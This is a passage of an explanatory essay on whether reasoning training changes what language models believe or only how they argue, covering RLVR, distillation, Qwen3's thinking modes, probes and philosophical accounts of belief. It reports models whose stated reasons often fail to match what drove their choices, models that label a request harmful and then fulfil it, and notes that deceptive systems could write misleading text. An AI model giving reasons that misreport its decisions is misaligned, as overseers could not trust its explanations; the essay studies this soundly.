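# Does Reasoning Training Change What a Language Model Believes, or Only How It Argues?

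## Reasoning training and the two modes of one model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since the end of 2024, the leading models have also written out long stretches of reasoning before they answer, which their developers teach them to do in a late stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use that training successfully. The gains in mathematics and programming are large, but it is much less clear what else changes. The training may change what a model holds true, how it judges moral cases or which requests it refuses. Or it may only add more argument before the same answers. A popular test is to switch the reasoning off and compare the answers, but this is less informative than it looks because of how developers build these models.

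### How a model writes, and what a thinking trace is

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, stay fixed throughout. Written reasoning can help because what the model writes early in a reply becomes input for what it writes later.

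Developers first set a model's weights by pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pre-trained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training covers everything after pre-training: fine-tuning on example instructions, training on human preferences and, in newer models, reasoning training.

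The base model of a reasoning model is that model as it stood before reasoning training. Some base models come straight from pre-training and others have already learned to follow instructions, so it is worth checking which kind is meant. Reasoning training also builds on what the base model has already learned. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including a stage of some 5 trillion tokens with a raised share of science, code and reasoning text. Qwen3's pre-training had therefore included a great deal of worked reasoning before the models were trained to produce it.

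The thinking trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, usually between special markers that let an application hide it. When Lambert asks two DeepSeek models for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek V3 writes one immediately, while DeepSeek R1 first writes several paragraphs of planning (bowls, verbs for swimming, a possible theme, a reminder to avoid clichés). On hard problems, a trace can run to thousands of tokens. Outsiders cannot always read the trace. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, users of its Claude models see at most a summary written by a different model.

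### RLVR: reinforcing answers that check out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, needs problems whose answers a program can check. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes a solution and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short script then extracts the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the script runs tests. In training, the model generates several answers to each problem, the script checks them, and the weights are adjusted to make the correct answers more probable. This process is repeated on the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times.

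GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for the weight update, scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. In the notation of Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, answer i with reward rᵢ gets the score

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight sampled answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

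In the basic recipe, the reward depends only on the final answer, and GRPO gives every token of a response the same score. A useless digression in a response that ends correctly gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. Lambert lists small extra rewards that some developers add for the trace's format, language or length. None of them depends on whether the trace produced the answer, so RLVR allows reasoning text that doesn't contribute to the answer. Many developers have also dropped the penalty that used to keep a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

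The amount of training can be small. The Qwen Team used 3,995 problems for this stage, and over 170 training steps its largest model went from 70.1 to 85.1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24), a set of 30 hard competition problems for high-school students. The gains do not always spread far beyond the subject of the training problems. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model that had already had reasoning training, for 200 further steps of GRPO on biology questions. Its biology accuracy rose from 30.5% to 51.0%, but its average on chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use rose by only 1.2 points. Training on chemistry raised chemistry accuracy by nearly 28 points and the average in the other areas by 1.6. Researchers disagree about whether gains like these are new abilities or more reliable use of existing ones.

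### Distillation: imitating a stronger model's reasoning

In distillation, a stronger model that already reasons well writes out traces and answers, and the student learns to predict that text token by token, much as it learned from documents in pre-training. The student is therefore trained on the teacher's wording and whatever habits it contains, whereas in RLVR a model is scored only on whether its result is right and finds its own wording by trial and error.

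In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore trains on its own text, as in RLVR, which may affect how much else about the student changes. Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation on reasoning tasks, plausibly because a model that trains on its own output strays less from where it began. If that is right, a model distilled on its teacher's text is more likely to pick up the teacher's views and mannerisms.

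### How Qwen3 came to have two modes

A hybrid model is one set of weights that can answer with or without a thinking trace. Qwen3 is the best documented example and the one that researchers use most in the experiments below. The Qwen Team made its flagship models in four stages.

1. A "cold start". An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. The team threw out wrong answers, obvious guesses and solutions whose summary contradicted the thinking, then fine-tuned the new model on a small remainder. This is distillation.
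2. RLVR on the 3,995 problems.
3. "Thinking mode fusion". The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with traces and direct answers. The model from stage 2 wrote the traces itself, on the problems from stage 1. The direct answers covered a wider range, including creative writing, role-play and translation.
4. General reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards for following instructions, for matching human preferences and for obeying the mode switch.

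In Stage 3, the thinking examples came from technical problems, while the direct examples covered nearly every subject. When the two modes later give different answers to, say, a moral question, the cause may be this difference in training examples rather than the reasoning.

The smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, acquired both modes through distillation instead of the four stages. They first imitated answers that larger Qwen3 models had written in each mode, then underwent on-policy distillation. This took about a tenth of the computation. Most academic experiments use these smaller models, so strictly speaking their results concern distilled models and bear on RLVR only indirectly.

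A user switches modes by adding a flag, /think or /no_think, to the message, and the model follows the last flag it finds. A developer can also force the non-thinking mode by placing an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, so that the model continues as if it had finished thinking. Software can also set an intermediate amount of thinking by cutting the trace off at a chosen length and inserting a sentence that says the model must answer now. The Qwen Team did not train the model to answer from a shortened trace and reports that this ability appeared by itself after stage 3.

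In practice, switching modes tends to change more than the trace. In its own tests, the Qwen Team sampled the two modes at different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen). It discouraged repetition on all tasks in the non-thinking mode but only on writing tasks in the thinking mode. On one programming benchmark, it also loosened the wording of the prompt for the thinking mode only. An experimenter who copies these settings is comparing the combined effects of mode, sampling settings and prompt wording, not the effect of the mode alone.

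### Where thinking can still be switched off

Commercial laboratories have been moving away from a simple on/off switch for thinking. Anthropic's documentation for late 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models on which thinking cannot be turned off. Claude Haiku 5.5 still allows users to turn it off, except at the two highest effort settings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 allows them to turn off only the thinking that comes before the response. On the reasoning effort scale described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the lowest setting is "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and "low" for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Google Cloud's documentation, thinking cannot be turned off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since Gemini 3, developers set a level that caps how deeply the model thinks (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini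 3*).

So outside researchers cannot run the on/off experiment on several of the strongest models. They can compare low effort with high, but the model may produce a reasoning trace at both settings, and the same setting leads to very different amounts of thinking across providers. To compare thinking with no thinking, they depend on older or smaller commercial models and on open hybrids. For example, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes tests of Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 models in both modes. Thinking raised the score of the 27-billion-parameter version from 53.4 to 67.0 and lowered that of the 4-billion version from 58.6 to 54.0.

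Many current models also choose whether to think, which makes their two modes harder to compare. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper, describes one way to train this choice. The model answers each question several times in both modes, and training rewards the mode whose answers scored better on average. A model trained this way thinks mostly on questions where thinking improves its answers. If a researcher then sorts its answers by whether a trace appeared, the two groups contain different questions, so comparing them is poor evidence of what thinking changes.

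### pass@k, probes and AUROC

Answers vary from one sample to the next, so a single try says little about what a model can do. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, a researcher draws n answers to a problem (n at least as large as k), counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Suppose 2 answers in 100 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 98/100, or 0.02. For k = 50 the fraction reduces to (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), about 0.25, and pass@50 is about 0.75. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, gives 0.64, and on average it comes out too low.

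The same model rarely solves this problem in one try but usually solves it at least once in fifty. Training could raise pass@1 from 0.02 to 0.9, while pass@50 could rise only from 0.75 to 1. This is why the dispute over what RLVR adds depends so much on the choice of k.

Other experiments use probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

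AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### Switching the mode and training the model

Nearly all the evidence on whether reasoning training changes a model's views comes from two comparisons. In the mode comparison, one trained hybrid model answers the same question with thinking on and with thinking off, so the weights are identical and only the text before the answer differs. In the training comparison, a model answers the question before and after reasoning training, so the weights differ.

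The mode comparison is simple to run, but it cannot settle the question alone, because the non-thinking mode has been through the training too. Suppose a base model endorses some claim 40% of the time, and after reasoning training it endorses the claim 70% of the time in both modes. The comparison shows no difference, so an experimenter might conclude that reasoning doesn't change the model's opinions, even though training has moved them by 30 points. An experimenter could also make the opposite mistake and credit training with an effect that step-by-step reasoning would produce without it. Suppose the trained model endorses the claim 40% of the time without a trace and 70% with one. If the base model would also have gone from 40% to 70% when asked to reason step by step, then writing out reasons changes the answer, and training added nothing to the effect.

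The mode comparison measures the effect of having a trace before the answer, in a model that has learned to write traces. This is useful for understanding how the trained model works.

The training comparison addresses the right question but is harder to do well. The differences between Qwen3-8B and its pre-trained base reflect all of its post-training, including instruction-following and preference training, and a purely pre-trained model may not treat the prompt as a question. Other models allow cleaner comparisons. Tülu 3's RLVR training started from a model that already followed instructions, and Lambert singles out Olmo 3 Think, whose developers published the model's state and training data from every stage. Researchers can therefore compare the model just before and just after a single stage.

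### Reasoning in the answers that should have none

Another weakness of the mode comparison is that switching reasoning off does not fully remove it. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME24, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For comparison, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older instruction-following model that writes no reasoning traces. They also counted reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all responses.

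| Test | Model and mode | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflective words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24% | 4,062 | 184 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60% | 703 | 0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 83% | 958 | 646 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 93% | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% | 775 | 0 |
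| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48% | 1,365 | 616 |
| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 59% | 7,451 | 66,152 |

Turning thinking off cuts the number of reflective words on AIME24 to under 2% of the number with thinking on. But the answers, which are supposed to be direct, still average 4,062 tokens, more than a third of the length with thinking on. In one of them, the model leaves its thinking block empty as instructed but works through a geometry problem in the visible answer, writes "Wait", calls its own step incorrect, and ends with a wrong result. Wang and colleagues call this leakage. They used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check the outputs of three sizes of Qwen3, and it detected reasoning in the visible text of 92–100% of the thinking-off answers.

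That last figure is less damning than it sounds, because any ordinary worked solution counts as reasoning in the visible text, and the geometry problem that Wang and colleagues print opens with a request to reason step by step. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also loose, since the models belong to different generations and had different pre-training.

Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. From one pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, they made a version trained only on direct answers and a hybrid trained on a mixture of direct answers and traces written by DeepSeek-R1, with 80,000 examples each. Then they tested both with thinking turned off. On MATH500, the direct-only version scored 53% with 430 tokens and no reflective words, while the hybrid scored 77% with 2,971 tokens and more than 64,000 reflective words. Distillation on reasoning traces had therefore changed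 the hybrid's non-thinking mode, which supports the worry about using that mode as a stand-in for a model without reasoning training. The effect was uneven, though. On AIME24, the same hybrid produced only one reflective word and scored 5%, against 2% for the direct-only version.

Wang and colleagues found that leaked reasoning fell sharply when they used more data and trained on traces first and the mixture second. On MATH500, their improved recipe shortened thinking-off answers from 1,086 tokens to 586, and accuracy stayed at about 63%. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, length also fell by half, but accuracy dropped from 81% to 61%, so the model seems to have needed the leaked reasoning there. A small difference between modes could therefore mean either that the trace doesn't affect the answer or that the model reasoned in both modes.

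The same group attributes leakage to the architecture. Both modes use the same feed-forward layers, which hold most of a network's weights, so training for one mode disturbs the other. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each mode its own copy of those layers and left the rest shared. On AIME24, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way used 0.35 reflective words per answer in non-thinking mode, compared with 6.0 after ordinary training of the same starting model. Accuracy was 45%, compared with 35%. The answers were still about 4,100 tokens long, so separate weights removed most of the reflective words but left much of the working.

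Adhinarta and colleagues also found that behaviour can pass between the two modes. They examined a method in which Qwen3 with thinking off learns from a copy of itself that has thinking on and can also see the reference solution. The solution made very little difference, and most of the improvement came from the non-thinking mode picking up thinking-mode behaviour.

Even a model sold as non-thinking may write out reasoning before it answers. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct without a thinking mode, but in the *Path-Lock Expert* tests it averaged 9,932 tokens per AIME24 problem and got 63% of the problems right. An experimenter who wants an answer with no reasoning before it has to leave the model no room to reason, for instance by accepting only a single word or letter, and then check that the model complied.

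## Believing, arguing and being disposed to act

A researcher has to decide what counts as a belief before measuring whether reasoning training changes what a model believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Believing something doesn't require actively thinking about it, since most of what a person believes isn't on her mind at any given moment.

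It is hard to know where to look for such an attitude in a language model. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements with their atomic numbers and ended on the correct answer, cobalt. It is unclear whether the model believed all along that the answer was cobalt, because its weights apparently held the order of the elements but its first answer was wrong.

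### Four things that "believes" can mean

Stored information is what the weights encode, whether or not the model outputs it when asked. Researchers look for it with probes. A linear probe multiplies the activations at one layer by a set of learned numbers, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction, such as "true" or "false". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to check for this by removing the information and seeing whether the model's predictions change. Its experiments showed that a property can be easy to detect with a probe and still not matter to the model's prediction.

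Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, a vector taken from the activations steered the output even though three decoding methods, including a probe, could not read the answer. Probe results are harder to interpret in reasoning models, because activations reflect the prompt and the trace as well as the weights. If the trace already contains the word "cobalt", a probe applied after it may only be detecting that word.

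The answer given is what the model outputs when asked, so the test is to ask it, preferably many times. This works well for strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked models for probabilities, such as the probability that a patient has chronic kidney disease, and used each one to predict the model's responses to other prompts about the same case. For the best models, that probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

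For weaker models, it was a much poorer guide, and the framing of the question mattered more. A bet at 2:1 odds and an instruction to act above a probability of 33% should lead to the same choice, but weaker models often needed more confidence to bet. So asking one question in only one way can give the wrong impression of a model's view, and a hybrid model's answer may also depend on which mode it is in.

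Commitment is the point in a trace at which the eventual answer is already fixed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for it in three ways:

- They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to a given step. Ordinary linear probes performed near chance, and only a type that pools information across the whole sequence succeeded, so a failed probe may just be the wrong probe.
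- They cut the trace off and made the model answer at once. This puts the model in a situation that it would not have reached by itself.
- They gave the partial trace to another model and asked whether the trace had settled on an answer. That can detect only what the text discloses.

High confidence from the probe doesn't always mean the model has committed to an answer, either. In one of their examples, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer about Python until the model's reasoning identified that the question was about a different version of the language.

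Another test of commitment is resampling, in which the researcher keeps the trace up to some point, lets the model continue from there many times and checks whether the endings agree. Smolin and Wilder did something similar with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They sampled five stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which stretch the model was given. The weights were the same, so this is evidence about the effect of reasoning text, not training. It suggests that these models often had no settled estimate before they reasoned.

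A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many prompts. Smolin and Wilder tested for one by putting 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 patients, 500 positions in the party game Werewolf and 500 social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. For each case, they then inferred a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief. The chance of a "yes" on a given decision follows

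logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. If a model's responses hang together, the z inferred from some of them should predict the others. For highly capable models, it did so with scores of 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure that generalises AUROC. Letting z be two numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

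A test like this covers only the prompts the researcher thought of, and it doesn't show what inside the model produces the pattern. The strength of a belief may also be a poor guide to its stability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that propositions with similar support can differ systematically in stability.

### What philosophers require of a belief

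Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that stores its content. Dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to act and react as a believer would. Interpretationists ask whether treating a system as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews a range of these theories and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents (systems built around a language model) to have beliefs. The theories differ more on what counts as evidence of belief, which matters for reasoning training.

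In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling a model's internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
2. Coherence: "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite values, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
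3. Uniformity: the model encodes truth in the same way for cities as for numbers or plants.
4. Use: the model draws on the representation when it produces text. A researcher can check this by altering the representation and watching whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. Some published probes had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned some property that coincided with truth in the original data. Other researchers found some evidence against uniformity as well. The direction in activation space that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

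Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal a model's beliefs, partly because nobody can pay a language model to bet honestly. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that objection, at least for capable models and simple decisions.

Schwitzgebel thinks the internal machinery doesn't matter. In his view, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, much as being an extravert is. He includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and to avoid settling whether a machine has any, he defines "belief*", which requires only the behavioural part. A model believes* a statement if it

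- consistently outputs the statement when asked directly,
- frequently brings it up where it is relevant,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter, and
- keeps doing all this unless it meets contrary evidence.

Schwitzgebel judged that the language models of early 2025 did well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but had no belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

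These conditions come in degrees too. In *In Between* (2001), Schwitzgebel argued that people are often in states where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. He considers dispositionalism's ability to make sense of such cases a point in its favour. Moore (2023) rejects the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasting it with "deep" theories, on which a belief is whatever internal feature causes the pattern of behaviour.

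How a result is described could depend on the theory of belief used. Suppose training changed a model's answers on some subject but not its internal representation of truth. On Schwitzgebel's account, a stable change in the answers would be a change of belief*. On a representational account, the model might still have the same belief but use it differently.

Herrmann and Levinstein also distinguish belief change during training, when the weights change, from belief change within a single run, when a model takes in new text. They hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable during training, but think that some stability within a run may be a reasonable requirement. The training comparison measures the first kind of change, and the mode comparison measures the second.

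### Stated reasons and the reasons that fit the choices

"How a model argues" means what it writes in its thinking trace and any reasons it gives with its answer. Both can change while the answer stays the same. Reasoning text is rationalisation when it supports an answer that was fixed before the text was written.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how well models' stated reasons match their behaviour. In one task, a model chose which of two drugs would do more for patients over five years and named the attribute that mattered most. The drugs were rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and each was better than the other on at least one of these. Two other tasks had the same structure but concerned public policies and software. Each task had 400 problems for fitting and 100 for testing. Every problem appeared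 in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the labels A and B, and the model answered each version three times.

From the answers to the first 400 problems, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression,

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ β_f · d_f,

where d_f is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute f. The product β_f · d_f is that attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, that β₀ is zero, and that drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety and equal on the rest. The contributions are +1.5 and −2, so the regression gives A a 38% chance and predicts B, with safety as the driver. If the model picks B and names efficacy, the regression has predicted its choice, but the stated reason doesn't match.

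Across the three tasks and eight model settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of choices on the test problems. Adding up the attributes with equal weights predicted only 69.2%, so the models gave some attributes more weight than others. But the attribute that a model named was the one that drove its choice in only 61.0% of cases.

Close calls explain some of those mismatches, but not all. Where the two largest contributions were nearly equal, the stated reason and the driver differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches from three settings, all with thinking off or at minimal effort, and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while deleting the attribute the model had named changed it in 36%. So the regression was usually better than the model at identifying what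 the model's choice depended on.

The study also reports thinking and non-thinking settings separately. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Choices predicted, thinking off | Choices predicted, thinking on | Stated reason matches driver, thinking off | Stated reason matches driver, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
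| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

For the two GPT-5 models and Qwen3-14B, this comparison is between modes of the same model, and thinking brought the stated reasons closer to the drivers in every task. This counts against the view that thinking produces only decoration. But the GPT-5 results compare "minimal" reasoning effort with "low", so both settings may include some reasoning.

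Ministral differs because its two settings are separate sets of weights, one an instruction-following model and the other a reasoning model. Comparing them is closer to a test of training, though a loose one, since the two may differ in more than reasoning training. The reasoning model's stated reasons matched the driver of its choices less often, but its choices were also harder to predict, which makes that driver harder to identify.

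Freedman and Toni claim only that these models have a weak form of belief, confined to decisions of this kind. The problems they used are artificial, and the experiments don't show whether the priorities extend to anything else the models do.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a hybrid model gives a fact only with thinking on. Both modes use the same weights, so the stored information is the same. If the fact is a name that no reasoning could produce, and the model gives it regularly with thinking on, then the weights must contain it and the trace helps to retrieve it. If the model can work the fact out, as with cobalt, it may have stored only the premises. Either way, the model fails Schwitzgebel's demand for consistency, and "does it believe this?" has no clear yes-or-no answer. Reporting how often the fact appears in each mode, as the studies of factual errors do, is more informative.

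Researchers have also observed reasoning models labelling a request harmful and then fulfilling it. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they assumed otherwise. He regards them as in between believing and not believing. The comparison with models is limited, because fulfilling a request isn't the same as treating it as harmless. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest system and a deceptive one could believe the same things and write very different text, so output depends on more than belief. A model that fulfils a request it has labelled harmful might represent the harm correctly but have only a weak disposition to refuse. An experiment should therefore measure refusal and recognition of harm separately, or researchers may mistake a change in one for a change in the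 other.

In the third case, a model reaches the same moral verdict after training but justifies it differently. The new reason can imply different verdicts on other cases. If the model used to condemn a lie because it broke a promise and now condemns it because it hurt someone, its verdict on a harmless lie that breaks a promise should also change. An experimenter can test this by changing one feature of the case at a time, as Freedman and Toni did with their attributes. If the verdicts change as the new reason implies, a disposition has changed even though the original verdict has not. Otherwise, training has probably changed only the justification the model writes.

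Finally, a probe may be able to read an answer that the model never gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models without reasoning training on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. It paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. Scores from a probe beat scores from the model's output probabilities by 40% on average, with gaps from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

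This is weaker evidence of hidden belief than it sounds. The probe read the activations while the model was processing the question together with a candidate answer, so the experiment shows that the model can recognise a correct answer, not that it can recall one. People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled. The evidence also doesn't meet the condition of use, because nothing shows that the model uses the information when it writes.

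Other experiments come closer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model had output the wrong candidate, a probe could recover the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for such claims. The probe's reading must reverse when a small edit to the question reverses the right answer, and dummy probes of the same shape must do no better than guessing. Even when a result passes both checks, "stored information" is a safer description than "belief".

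### Three views and what they predict

We can distinguish three views of what reasoning training does. On the overlay view, it changes the text around a model's answers but not its beliefs or dispositions. On the elicitation view, it makes the model more reliable at using what it already had. Some evidence for this view comes from comparisons of base and reasoning models, which Boppana and colleagues mention in passing. These comparisons suggest that reasoning models repurpose knowledge from pre-training. On the installation view, training gives the model new abilities or dispositions.

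The table sets out what each view predicts when a researcher compares a model before and after reasoning training.

| | Overlay | Elicitation | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | The same questions right and wrong, with longer explanations | Fewer errors, mainly on facts that the base model sometimes gives or that a probe can read in it | Right answers that no amount of sampling or probing finds in the base model, or new kinds of error |
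| Values | The same verdicts with different justifications | More consistent verdicts, close to those the base model gives when asked to reason step by step | Verdicts that the base model rarely reaches under any prompt, including with thinking off |
| Refusals | The same requests refused, with more explanation | Refusals that follow more closely the base model's existing recognition of harm | A new tendency to refuse or comply that prompting the base model does not reproduce |
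| Internal representations | Changes only in what governs the style and length of the text | The same representations, used more often or at different moments | New representations, whose removal also removes the new behaviour |

Mathematics is already a problem for the overlay view, because thinking more than doubled Qwen3-8B's score on AIME24. Defenders of the view would have to say that working out an answer is different from changing one's mind, and limit the view to facts, values and refusals. That is a reasonable position, and comparing the model's responses with thinking on and off can test part of it. If verdicts or refusals change when thinking is switched on, the trace affects them rather than just explaining them. If they don't change, training may still have changed both modes together.

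Telling elicitation from installation is harder and requires the training comparison. To show that training installed something, a researcher has to show that the base model lacked it, and a failed search can't prove that. Without a probe, the right answers that Gekhman and colleagues could not get in 1,000 samples would have seemed absent from the model. A researcher can also wrongly conclude that the base model had an ability, because a model that samples enough answers to a multiple-choice question will get the right one by luck. The same training could also bring out existing ability in mathematics and install a new habit of complying with requests, so evidence of elicitation or installation in one area doesn't settle the question in others.

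## Factual errors with thinking on and off

A model can't deduce which record label represents a particular singer, so questions like this are a good way to find out which of its stored facts reach its answers. Most of the evidence comes from comparing answers with thinking on and off, so it concerns the effect of the reasoning trace rather than of reasoning training.

### A hundred tries at each question

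In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The models answered questions from two datasets without search tools or documents. SimpleQA-Verified has 1,000 difficult questions of the kind a person might ask. The other 1,000 questions came from EntityQuestions and follow four templates: who wrote X, who is married to X, which company produces X and which label represents X. All four have so many possible answers that lucky guesses should be rare. Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode.

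Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. The non-thinking mode didn't catch up over 100 tries, as it should have if thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely. Without thinking, then, the models have almost no chance of producing some right answers.

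For Qwen, the team used the developer's recommended sampling settings, which discard more of the unlikely tokens when thinking is off. That difference alone could keep rare right answers from appearing. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both modes and still showed the gain.

The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps, either. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more on questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than on simple ones. Few questions had those labels, so the comparison is rough.

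To sum up the effect for each model, they averaged the relative gain over all values of k, giving more weight to larger ones:

Ω = Σ k · (on_k − off_k) / off_k, divided by Σ k,

where on_k and off_k are pass@k in the two modes and k runs from 1 to 100. If thinking doubled pass@k everywhere, Ω would be 1. Weaker models had higher values, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that they have more knowledge they can't reach directly. Part of this is arithmetic, though. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a gain of one half, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as a tenth.

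### A trace with nothing in it

Thinking might help even on a question with no steps to work through, because each extra token gives the model another pass through the network, which it could use for computation that never appears in the text. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy on a single try was 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 0.206 with thinking off, and 0.554 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.457.

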